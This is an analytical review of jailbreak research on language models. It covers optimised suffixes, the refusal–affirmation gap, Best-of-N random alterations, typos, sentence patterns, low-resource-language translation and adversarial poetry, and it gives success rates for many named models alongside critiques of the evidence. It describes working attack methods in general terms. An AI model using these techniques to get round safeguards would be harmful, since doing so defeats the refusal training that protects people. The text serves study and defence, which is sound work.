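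The revised paper accordingly warns against naive comparisons between models that divide text into different tokens, but an older passage in its appendix still makes such a comparison. That passage puts the Llama models at 2 to 4 and describes the gaps in some Qwen models as large. The newer table awkwardly reverses this order, with Llama far ahead, though the models differ in size.

Within one model, the gap seems to be a more useful measure. On three small models, the kinds of suffix that lowered the gap more also got more answers. In 2025 the researchers concluded that closing the gap was "the primary driver" of reliable jailbreaks. The revised paper drops this claim and calls the pattern an internal consistency check, because the program had chosen the suffixes for their effect on the gap. Showing that the gap matters more than, say, suffix length would require testing suffixes chosen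 for another reason.

A separate experiment gives some independent support. Li and Liu subtracted a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones to find a direction that tracks refusal. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, their suffix moved the model's activity back along this direction 2.5 times as far as random text did. Removing the direction, with no suffix, raised the success rate on Qwen2.5 7B from 0% to 60%, close to the suffix's 52%. On the 0.5B model, though, removing it reached only 11%, compared with 25% for the suffix. The suffix therefore probably does more than weaken refusal, and Li and Liu suggest that it also pushes the model towards agreeing.

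### What happens at a full stop

The advice about run-on sentences comes from following a suffix one token at a time. For each token, the researchers calculated how far the harmful request and the suffix so far had raised its logit, compared with a neutral prompt:

lift = logit of the token in the suffix − logit of the same token after "How are you today?"

Li and Liu treat this lift as a proxy for the reward that a model learns to seek in RLHF. They plotted it for a sample suffix on each of three small models and found that it rose through a clause, dropped sharply after a full stop, then began to rise again. They report drops of 4.9 and 9.5 logit units at these boundaries. The refusal–affirmation gap shrank inside a sentence and could widen again once the sentence ended.

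The paper explains these measurements by claiming that "safety filters are re-invoked" at punctuation and penalise any harmful continuation, so an attacker should get the full harmful response before the first full stop. It cites *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, but that work doesn't support the explanation. There, the reward model scores the request and the complete response once, which ends the episode. Only the penalty for drifting away from the starting model applies at every token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement as the usual one.

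The reward model also has no role after this training, so it doesn't check the questions people type into the finished chatbot, at a full stop or anywhere else. A developer could build a separate safety classifier that checks text sentence by sentence, but the graphs show how the models themselves behave.

Training on whole answers could still leave a model with behavior that depends on punctuation. For the revised paper, Li and Liu looked for signs of this in two reward models that other groups had built. They gave each model a harmful request followed by a suffix, added the suffix one token at a time, and recorded how the score changed. The table gives the median change at sentence boundaries and in mid-clause. The rows use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

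| Measure | At a boundary | In mid-clause | Clearly lower at a boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own proxy | 15.97 | 21.13 | Yes |
| Reward model trained specifically on safety | −0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Reward model trained on helpfulness and safety together | 0.13 | 0.00 | No |

The researchers take the split result to mean that the saw-tooth is specific to safety training and doesn't come from a general preference for helpful text. They may be right, but one reward model of each kind is very little evidence, and a chatbot's training may well use a mixed reward signal like the one that showed no effect.

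The statistics also look stronger than they are. The paper's two positive results have tiny p-values, the larger about 4 in 100 million, from 1,850 observations. Those observations appear to be 37 positions in one suffix, repeated for 50 requests. A suffix that short has only a handful of sentence boundaries, so the test is strong evidence that something happens at those few places, but much weaker evidence about full stops in general.

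Predictability, which has nothing to do with safety, could account for much of the saw-tooth. In the middle of a clause, the preceding words make the next one easy to predict, so its logit is far higher than it would be straight after "How are you today?" At the start of a new sentence, many words could follow, so the increase is smaller. Running the same suffix after a harmless request would help separate this explanation from a safety-related one. Predictability explains the change in the gap less well, because the gap compares the same two lists of words at every position. But neither "Sorry" nor "Sure" is a natural next word halfway through a clause, so it isn't obvious what the gap measures there.

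Full stops may also matter because of how models store information. A chatbot's model reads from left to right, so the full stop is the first point at which it has the whole sentence. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this makes the full stop a natural place to encode the sentence as a whole. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested a similar idea by blanking out parts of a model's internal activity. In the later layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the activity at full stops and question marks alone was enough for the model to answer questions, and blanking out only that activity ruined its performance. The effect was less consistent in a DeepSeek model and in Gemma.

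If a model doesn't represent the full meaning of a request until the full stop, its tendency to refuse might well become stronger there. That would produce a real boundary effect without any safety check. Neither study tested refusals, so this is also a guess, but it doesn't require a mechanism that the training process lacks.

### Fluent suffixes and random characters

The suffixes don't fit the headlines well. Li and Liu used eight for each model family. Four of each eight are made of ordinary phrases, many of them complete sentences with full stops or exclamation marks, and the other four are jumbles of words. Many of the fluent suffixes finish several sentences before the model begins its answer, so they break the rule about never letting a sentence end.

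Perplexity is a standard way to measure how natural a piece of text looks to a language model:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p per token)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token based on the tokens before it. The new suffixes have a median perplexity of 23, which means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 23 equally likely tokens. The median for suffixes from GCG, the older search method that *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced, is 29,885.

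The paper presents this fluency as an advantage because some defences use a perplexity filter, which blocks text that looks too unlikely. Such a filter cut the success rate of the GCG suffixes from 64.7% to 1.0%, but cut that of the new suffixes only from 76.9% to 76.0%. Bad grammar would tend to raise a text's perplexity and make it easier for such a filter to catch.

The paper's results for individual suffixes support the same conclusion. Averaged over the 13 main models, a fluent suffix succeeded on 38% of AdvBench requests and a jumbled one on 24%. The longest suffix of each kind, made by joining three others together, did worst, at 22% for fluent and 17% for jumbled. The two kinds differ in more than grammar, so this isn't a clean test of good writing against bad, but the results don't support the idea that a huge, badly written prompt works best.

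Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test the kind of ungrammatical requests a person might write. The closest test is a control with random characters, which anyone could produce by pressing keys at random. The table shows its results on the same 13 models.

| Added to the request | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 4% |
| Random characters and a stock agreeable opening | 32% |
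| The agreeable opening alone | 35% |

The random characters contributed almost nothing to the attack's success, which came almost entirely from the agreeable opening. This opening is a version of the trick Wei and colleagues used in 2023 to illustrate competing objectives, and it needs no search program, run-on sentence or mistakes in the writing. Other researchers have directly tested a different method, misspelling or scrambling the request itself.

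### One suffix or eight

Il Sole 24 Ore reported success rates of 80% to 100% for "one-shot" attacks, which try each request only once. The 2025 version of the paper listed a one-shot rate for each of the 13 models. The revised version relabels the same 13 figures as the share of requests that got an answer with at least one of eight suffixes. The percentages count every answer that wasn't a refusal, even if it had little to do with the request.

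| Model | "One-shot" rate in 2025 | Any of eight suffixes in 2026 | Best single suffix in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 96.7% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.7% | 98.7% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.6% | 45.6% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.4% | 61.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 88.3% |

The 2025 version compared these results with those of other methods that had only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of comparison to a drug trial with different follow-up times. On Gemma 3 27B, the agreeable opening alone got 19.0% in one try, more than any of the eight suffixes did individually.

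The revised paper corrects the comparison by giving every method eight suffixes. It also uses a stricter definition of success, which requires an answer to be on topic and not a refusal. The table gives averages over the 13 models on AdvBench. The random text and the GCG suffixes both came with an agreeable opening.

| Method | One suffix | Any of eight | Any of eight with Gemini as judge (estimate) |
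|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 31.7% | 54.4% | 43.8% |
| GCG | 31.0% | 64.7% | 50.3% |
| Li and Liu | 31.0% | 76.9% | 58.0% |

On average, a carefully selected text does no better than random characters with one suffix, but clearly better with eight. The averages were similar on HarmBench, at 61.3%, 68.5% and 75.8% for eight suffixes. The program used the first 50 AdvBench requests in its search, but the suffixes did just as well on the other 470, so they weren't merely fitted to the first 50.

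The advantage comes from variety. If each suffix had an independent 31% chance on every request, eight of them would reach

1 − (1 − 0.31)^8 ≈ 0.95

or 95%. No method averaged that much, because some models and requests are much harder than others and because suffixes of one kind tend to fail on the same requests. Li and Liu measured this overlap as a correlation, which is 1 when two suffixes succeed and fail on exactly the same requests and about 0 when their results are unrelated. It averaged 0.54 for random text, 0.40 for GCG and 0.22 for their own suffixes. A second or third suffix from their set was therefore more likely to work where the first had failed.

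The difference mattered most on models that were hard to break. On Qwen2.5 72B, the eight new suffixes succeeded on 37.9% of requests, against 4.6% for GCG and 2.1% for random text. On weaker models, the methods often performed similarly. GCG did better on two small Gemma models, and random text did slightly better on Llama 3.2 1B for HarmBench requests.

All these rates depend on a lenient judge, a small chat model without refusal training. It decided whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was on topic, and it was told to count an answer as on topic if it contained any relevant information. It was not told to assess whether the answer was harmful or whether anyone could use it. The judge's labels matched the researchers' fairly well on 300 answers, but the researchers used the same two criteria.

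Google's Gemini was a stricter judge, confirming only 73% of the successes that the first judge had found in the sample. The researchers used its verdicts to estimate the last column of the table. Their method still led, but by a smaller margin. A score like StrongREJECT, which reflects how specific and convincing an answer is, might well lower the rates further.

### Newer and closed models

Li and Liu found their suffixes on small open-weight models and then reused them on larger models from the same families. The suffixes also worked on Mistral 7B, a tougher test because it comes from another developer. At least one of six suffixes succeeded on 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.7% for the agreeable opening alone, and the best single suffix succeeded on 76.0%.

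The result was weaker for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 had claimed a success rate above 75%, but in the revised paper the best suffix reached 50.4% and the agreeable opening alone reached 41.5%. With stricter instructions to the judge, these figures fell to 35.6% and 29.6%. Suffixes from the Llama and Gemma searches did much worse than the opening alone, at 13% and 16%. Random characters without the opening never worked.

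The blog post doesn't give the number of tries or the definition of success behind its figure, so the two results may not measure the same thing. In the paper, the best suffix adds only about nine percentage points to what an old trick already achieves. The test also had gpt-oss-20b begin with its final answer, apparently without the reasoning it normally writes first. Someone using an ordinary chat window usually couldn't arrange that.

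The researchers accessed four other models through a chat service that didn't provide logits. They pooled their suffixes and compared the result with the agreeable opening.

| Model | Pooled suffixes | Agreeable opening alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.0% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The difference on Claude Haiku 4.5, the only one of the four models whose parameters aren't public, is small enough to be due to chance. The differences on the other three are too large for that, but they may come partly from the extra tries that pooling allows.

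The opening itself also did much worse here. It worked on 56% of requests to Llama 3.1 70B in the main tests, but on only 8% of requests to Llama 3.3 70B through the chat service. These are different models, but the set-up may matter as well. If it does, the high rates in the main tests are a weaker guide to what an ordinary user could achieve.

### External filters and further training

The blog post argues that developers can't rely on a model's own training and need external filters as well. It then recommends a filter that Palo Alto Networks sells. The company has a financial interest in that conclusion, but the revised paper contains good evidence for it.

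That evidence comes from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta released with open weights. Li and Liu ran it on every answer and counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer passed. The success rate for any of eight suffixes fell from 76.9% to 17.5%, for GCG from 64.7% to 8.5%, and for random text from 54.4% to 6.1%. The program hadn't designed the suffixes to get past a classifier, so an attacker who adapted to Llama Guard 3 might do better.

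The classifier helped least on Qwen2.5 72B, where the rate fell only from 37.9% to 30.4%. The researchers suggest that the harm in these answers was subtler and so harder to spot. Another possibility is that many of the answers were harmless and the classifier was right to let them through, since the judge had checked only whether they were on topic and not refusals.

The revised paper also tests whether more refusal training can fix the weakness in the model itself. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models to refuse requests with the four fluent suffixes, and mixed in harmless examples. They left the four jumbled suffixes out of the training to see whether the models would learn to refuse those too. Then they ran their search again on the retrained models, as an attacker might.

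| Test | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Suffixes used in the training | 88% → 32% | 88% → 0% |
| Suffixes kept out of the training | 83% → 64% | 31% → 2% |
| New suffixes found after the training | 56% | 0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% → 8% | 0% → 2% |

The training largely failed on the smaller model. It weakened the suffixes used in training, but the others still worked on most requests, and a new search soon found replacements. The training worked on the 7B model, where it also protected against jumbled suffixes that looked nothing like the training examples. The new search found no working suffixes for that model, and its refusals of harmless requests barely increased.

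This is hard to reconcile with the blog post's claim that determined attackers "can, and will" get around a model's training because of the mathematics of the gap. The softmax gives every token some probability, so a compliant answer is always possible, but that doesn't mean someone can find a text that makes one likely. The 7B result comes from one training method and one limited search, and a stronger attacker might still have broken the model.

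## Typos, random capitals and repeated tries

Several studies that added typos, scrambled words and stray capitals to harmful requests give only limited support to the claim that bad grammar defeats safety training. Heavy typos sometimes get an answer from small open-weight models on a single try. Random changes to the text also worked on the leading models of 2024, but usually only after many tries. In a November 2026 audit, changes in writing style had little effect on GPT-5.5 and two recent Claude models.

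### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Best-of-N attack, in which a program scrambles letters, switches capitals and alters some characters at random while keeping the request readable. N is the maximum number of tries.

The researchers tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers then read every answer it flagged to remove false successes. They counted an answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete.

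| Model | 100 tries | 500 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 68% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 56% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 11–15% | 24% | 50% |

The range for Gemini is an estimate from the share of successes that came within the first 100 tries. When the researchers sent each request once, unchanged, Claude answered 0.6% of the requests and Gemini answered none.

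The attack also worked on 52% of requests to a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce something harmful. The later conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* adds reasoning models such as o1 to the list. Making 100 tries per request on GPT-4o cost only $9 in total. All these models are now old, so the figures are not a guide to current chatbots.

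### Reading the power law

Success kept rising with more tries, but more and more slowly. Hughes and colleagues fitted this curve to each model:

−ln(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are positive constants. The left side is zero when every request succeeds, so b describes how quickly the attack's success rate approaches 100%.

For Claude, the left side of the equation falls from −ln 0.41, or about 0.89, after 100 tries to −ln 0.78, or about 0.25, after 10,000. The second value is 28% of the first, which makes b about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in tries therefore multiplies the left side by 10^(−0.28), or about 0.53. That gives a success rate of 62% after 1,000 tries and, if the trend continued, 88% after 100,000.

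The paper probably swaps the 500-try figures for GPT-4o and Claude, which are the other way round in the table above. The curve through Claude's other two results predicts 56% at 500 tries, and the same calculation for GPT-4o predicts 69%, which supports the order in the table.

The slow growth means that some requests are much harder than others. If every request to Claude had the same chance of succeeding on each try, a chance of about 0.5% would explain the 41% success rate after 100 tries, but more than 99% of requests would then have succeeded within 1,000 tries. Largely the same requests were difficult on most of the models, which suggests that the difficulty depends partly on what the user asks for.

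The researchers used the first 1,000 tries to predict the result after 10,000 and were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were too low for the models that proved most vulnerable. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers a possible reason, which is that the curve isn't a true power law and its exponent grows with the number of tries. In Biroli's model, an altered request succeeds with probability

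p = e^(−α − η/T)

where α is the request's basic resistance, η is an extra barrier that depends on the particular alteration, and T is the temperature. If α follows a bell curve across requests, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law implies, and success approaches 100% faster. Fits to 100 altered versions predicted the results for 10,000 on small open-weight models. Most of these experiments added noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, though, so they are less direct evidence about typing errors.

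### Noise compared with asking again

Hughes and colleagues sent each original request 500 times and compared the results with those of 500 altered tries, to separate the effect of the noise from that of repetition. If the paper's figures for GPT-4o and Claude are indeed swapped, the altered text succeeded 3.5 times as often on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22 times as often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These ratios imply that repetition alone worked on about 19% of requests to GPT-4o, 7% to Gemini and 3% to Claude.

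Random changes to a request help a lot, at least when the attacker can retry. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same text every time, so repeating the original request hardly helped. Altered requests still worked, because the changes supplied much of the variety that the model's sampling would otherwise have provided. Their final success rate was 0.7 percentage points lower than at the usual temperature of 1 on Claude 3 Opus, and 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

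The researchers found no pattern in the alterations that worked, and resending a successful version got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. They conclude that the attack exploits randomness rather than finding reliable weaknesses. This seems mostly right, but the rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 46%, which is too high for pure luck. If every version of a request were equally likely to work, one found after hundreds of tries would almost never work again. Some versions must be much more effective than others, even if nobody can tell which in advance.

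The experiment also didn't test well-written variations as a control, and these might provide as much variety as typos. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense questions, written in good English, worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o on the first try. Noise needed about 100 tries to reach 50%. The test sets and judges differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that poor spelling is a rather inefficient way to get round refusals.

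### Typos in a single try

Making one set of typos and asking once is a better test of the headline. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) did this in *Latent Undertow* with 50 harmful requests and three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. They made a light version of each request, averaging about three ordinary slips, and a heavy version with a typo in every second word. The models always output their most likely next token, so differences in the answers came from the typos, not random sampling.

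Across 294 comparisons, typos changed the model's decision 27 times. In 15 cases a refusal became an answer, mostly with heavy typos, but in the other 12 the model became more cautious. The reported rate for heavy typos is 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen. These rates add up to about 22 cases, more than the 15 in which a refusal became an answer, so they probably count changes in both directions.

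The best evidence on larger and newer models comes from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which rewords 440 requests on 44 topics in 20 ways. Six of the rewordings change the writing style, for example with misspellings, slang or uncommon dialects. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested all 20 on a range of models. The table shows how often some of those models complied.

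| Model | Original wording | Average of six writing styles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.2% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6% | 39.0% |

The increases for the three closed models were close to zero, and much smaller than the increase from persuasive wording on the two Claude models. The small open-weight models were more sensitive, especially the smallest. Slang had the largest effect on GPT-5.5, at 26.1%, while the other five styles averaged 17.9%.

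An average can hide a larger effect from one style, so this result doesn't show that misspellings have no effect. The compliance rates are also less alarming than they look, because the test set includes topics such as legal advice. A different judge rated only 3.4% of GPT-5.5's answers to the original requests as unsafe.

Models that accept images show a similar improvement between generations. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), small changes to pictures and text moved GPT-4.1's refusal rate by more than 25 percentage points, but moved the rates of the GPT-5 and Gemini families by less than 5 points on average. Visual noise raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82%.

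### Sentence patterns and nonsense questions

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) from Northeastern University, MIT and Meta asked whether a model learns to associate a sentence pattern with a topic and then relies on the pattern more than the meaning. They define a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a name. In their best-known example, a model correctly answered "France" when asked "Where is Paris located?" It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar pattern.

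Hurley repeated this example in *Who needs coding?* for the technology site IT Brew, but it isn't typical of the main experiment. The researchers trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open-weight model, on 21,606 examples in which each topic had its own sentence pattern. When they kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy stayed at 90% to 93%. With random words, it fell to between 13% and 24%. Putting otherwise normal questions into another topic's pattern cut accuracy from over 90% to between 40% and 51%. The models had learned to rely on patterns, but usually not enough to give the expected answer when the words were nonsense.

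Shaib and colleagues then tested whether OLMo 2 7B would refuse 1,000 harmful requests. Before or after each request, they added an instruction from a set of step-by-step reasoning exercises whose training examples contained no refusals. They also tried variations of the instruction. The model refused 40% of the unmodified requests.

| What they added | Refusals when placed before | Refusals when placed after |
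|---|---|---|
| The exact instruction | 2.5% | 12.9% |
| Same pattern, synonyms | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| Same pattern, opposite meanings | 19.5% | 25.9% |
| Same pattern, random words | 21.5% | 54.9% |
| Same meaning, different pattern | 34.9% | 27.1% |

The rest of the table doesn't fit the researchers' explanation for the fall in refusals from 40% to 2.5% very well. If the sentence pattern caused the fall, synonyms should have worked about as well as the exact instruction, but they barely helped. More likely, the model recognised a familiar exercise instruction and began the exercise. The experiment counted refusals, not harmful answers, so an irrelevant response to the exercise would also have lowered the rate. Instructions from mathematics exercises mostly had the opposite effect, raising the refusal rate in eight of ten versions, to as high as 78.5%.

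The abstract also says the method bypasses refusals in GPT-4o, but the main evidence is a single example about how to "bomb" a job interview, tested on the smaller GPT-4o mini. The researchers did not test any reasoning models.

Sentence form affects refusals, and the clearest evidence comes from grammatically correct requests. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, all commands, in seven other forms. They tested 16 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters and allowed ten tries per request. Conditional sentences were the most effective form on every model, raising the success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points over plain commands.

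The past tense looks like one case of a wider weakness. On Gemma 2 2B, with a single try, harmful requests got through 24% of the time as conditional sentences, 17% as past-tense questions and 11% as present-tense questions. The model refused every request phrased as a plain command. When the researchers strengthened an internal feature that responds to commands, the model also refused all the harmful requests it had answered in other forms. Strengthening random features made it refuse only 18% of the time. Refusal in this model seems to depend partly on whether a request sounds like an order, which has little to do with how well it is written.

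### Why spelling matters to a model that reads tokens

A misspelling can split a common word into several rarer tokens, and a stray capital can also change the tokens. The model must then infer the intended word from these pieces and the surrounding text, which large models do well. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes earlier tests in which GPT-4 handled misspellings better than other models and almost as well as humans.

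David and colleagues measured how typos change the internal activity of smaller models. They replaced single letters without changing the number of tokens and treated the activity at each token as a direction in space. A typo turned that direction by 43 to 56 degrees at the affected word, but within about ten tokens, less than 15% of the change remained.

A typo could weaken a refusal if it obscures a word that strongly prompts one. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested a related idea on small open-weight models by replacing the word most likely to trigger a refusal in each harmful request. The models refused less often, but their answers became only slightly more harmful. Typos are also so common that refusal training probably covers many of them. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real messages to chatbots contain typos or grammatical errors.

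### Safety classifiers and altered characters

Typos can cause more trouble for the systems that monitor a chatbot than for the chatbot itself. Some developers use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of the text. David and colleagues trained one on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious messages, and set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It caught 97.4% of malicious messages in their original form, but 85.4% with a few ordinary mistakes added. Such mistakes rarely changed the chatbot's own answers.

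The probe read only the end of the message, where the researchers had put several of the typos. Training it on typos raised detection to 93.8%. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activity there raised detection to 98.7%, because the typos' effect had mostly faded by that point.

Classifiers that read the text itself have a similar problem. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small classifier (0.6 billion parameters) that missed 67.5% of harmful Russian requests after one kind of character substitution. After its developers corrected a mismatch in the training data and retrained it, it missed 12.5%. But the final version flagged 13.9% of harmless requests with altered text, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones. Over several rounds of training, reducing one type of error often increased the other.

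These results fit Shen and colleagues' finding that typos made DAN scripts work again after OpenAI had apparently blocked their familiar wording. Typos more easily disrupt a safeguard that relies on recognising particular text than a capable chatbot that understands what the user means. But the measurements come from small classifiers and don't show how well the leading companies' systems handle altered text.

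### Learners' English and dialects

Language learners make different mistakes than a program that scrambles letters does. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) added four types of learners' errors to test questions, but it measured social bias, not refusals, so it can't show whether someone with imperfect English is more likely to get a harmful answer.

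Dialects differ from broken English because they follow their own grammar. The available evidence suggests that safeguards may treat some dialects more strictly than standard English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work in which systems for detecting harmful content disproportionately flagged African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often scored texts in this dialect lower than equivalent texts in standard English. The models' agreement with human preferences was also about 4% lower for the dialect.

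Dialect may have little effect on refusals. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of prompts containing tweets in African American English and 39% of those in standard English, while two other models refused almost none of either. The prompts asked for judgements about the tweets, not harmful help, so the results are better evidence about over-refusal than about jailbreaks.

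## Translation, poetry and stories

Translating a harmful request, turning it into a poem or hiding it in a story changes what kind of text it is, which a typo does not. The result is well-formed and keeps much the same meaning, but looks nothing like an ordinary question. In a single try, these changes have had larger effects than typos. In 2023, GPT-4 complied with 53% of a set of harmful requests in Zulu and 1% in English. In 2025, 20 hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time across 25 models, though results varied enormously among the leading developers' models.

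### Languages with little training data

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages. Four of the languages were "low-resource", meaning that little text in them is available for training models. They sent each version to GPT-4 once and translated the answers back into English. People then labelled each answer as compliance, a refusal or unclear, with "unclear" covering nonsense and replies that neither helped nor refused.

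| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (not translated) | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Italian | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| Arabic | 4% | 94% | 3% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| Ukrainian | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Hebrew | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| Thai | 10% | 86% | 4% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Guarani (low-resource) | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Hmong (low-resource) | 29% | 5% | 67% |
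| Scots Gaelic (low-resource) | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Zulu (low-resource) | 53% | 17% | 30% |

The paper's best-known figure is 79%, the share of requests that got through in at least one of the four low-resource languages, which gives the attacker four tries per request. Counted the same way, the share was 22% for Ukrainian, Hebrew, Thai and Bengali, and 11% for Italian, Mandarin, Arabic and Hindi. Requests in a single low-resource language got through 35% of the time on average.

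If success in one low-resource language had been unrelated to success in the others, the combined rate would have been

1 − (1 − 0.53)(1 − 0.43)(1 − 0.29)(1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.84

or 84%, not far above the measured 79%. A request that failed in Zulu therefore still had a good chance in Scots Gaelic. This differs from Best-of-N, where some requests stayed hard through thousands of random changes.

The Hmong results show why the unclear answers matter. GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, so a judge that counted every other answer as a success would have ranked Hmong first, with a 95% success rate. Human labelers found a rate of 29%. GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request into English. It also repeated phrases, explained what a virus was, or took the "script" in a hacking request for the script of a play. In Hmong and Guarani, the model refused much less often, but it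 had also lost much of its ability to answer.

Even the compliant answers tended to be worse. Yong and colleagues found them less detailed than the answers a popular role-play script obtained in English, and they suspect that GPT-4 wrote better in English. Their finding agrees with Souly and colleagues' disappointing results in Scots Gaelic and with the jailbreak tax that Nikolić and colleagues measured for translation.

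The researchers call the weakness mismatched generalisation, meaning that GPT-4 could use Zulu well enough to help but hadn't learned to refuse in it. They couldn't inspect OpenAI's training data, but the pattern across languages supports their explanation. Refusals carried over almost perfectly to Italian and mostly to Hindi, but largely failed in languages with little available text.

OpenAI may have blocked some older tricks by then. Base64, which had worked on 34% of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-4, worked on only 0.2% of the AdvBench requests. The two sets of requests differ, but a gap that large suggests a new safeguard, although it didn't stop requests translated into Zulu. Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem before publishing, and they described the method in full because anyone with a translation tool could work it out.

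### Eighteen languages in 2026

A more recent multilingual test is reassuring about widely used languages but doesn't settle whether models still comply with harmful requests in rare ones. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 18 languages in January 2026.

That evaluation didn't measure refusals. The five models acted as judges and had to decide whether a request or an answer was harmful. The score was F1, which combines the share of a model's alarms that were correct (precision) with the share of harmful items it caught (recall):

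F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Language made little difference on a public set of requests in 17 languages. On a scale where a perfect judge would score 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.88 in English and between 0.84 and 0.87 in every other language. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast varied a little more, from 0.87 in English to 0.79 in Thai.

The researchers' own test set, based on AI rules and safety guidelines from different countries, was much harder. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.84 on its requests, Gemini 3 Pro 0.69 and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 0.33. GPT-5.2 scored 0.91 in Arabic, 0.89 in English and 0.74 in Japanese, its worst language. Because the content follows each country's rules, the low Japanese score may reflect unfamiliarity with Japan's rules more than weak Japanese.

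The report's summary ranks Grok last for multilingual safety, at 45.97%, the same figure it gives for Grok's compliance with regulations. The multilingual figure is probably a copying mistake, because the detailed results average about 62%, which would put Grok ahead of Doubao.

The 18 languages included none of Yong and colleagues' four low-resource languages, and a model that can recognise a harmful request may still answer it. We therefore can't infer from GPT-5.2's good scores how it would respond to a harmful request in Zulu.

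Under a jailbreak that Ma and colleagues don't identify, Grok's answers were safe 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese. The request had been altered beyond plain translation, so this doesn't repeat the 2023 experiment. Chinese training data is plentiful, so a general shortage can't explain the gap, but the data used to train models to refuse may still be mostly English.

### Harmful requests as poems

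Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models from nine developers. They belong to Icaro Lab, a joint effort of the Italian company DEXAI and Sapienza University of Rome. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian on weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI systems escaping control. Each poem describes a short scene in metaphors and ends with an explicit instruction. They sent each poem once, with no follow-up messages.

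The lab also ran a larger experiment with AILuminate, a set of 1,200 harmful requests from the industry group MLCommons. The AI model DeepSeek-R1 turned each request into verse, using five of the hand-written poems as style examples. The researchers then sent both the original prose and the verse to every model. The table shows the average results for each developer.

| Developer (number of models) | Hand-written poems | AILuminate in prose | AILuminate in verse |
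|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (3) | 92% | 10% | 72% |
| Google (3) | 88% | 9% | 66% |
| Mistral AI (3) | 87% | 22% | 71% |
| Alibaba's Qwen (2) | 80% | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI (2) | 75% | 6% | 52% |
| Meta (2) | 70% | 8% | 47% |
| xAI (2) | 40% | 12% | 35% |
| Anthropic (3) | 30% | 2% | 5% |
| OpenAI (5) | 26% | 2% | 9% |
| All 25 models | 62% | 8% | 43% |

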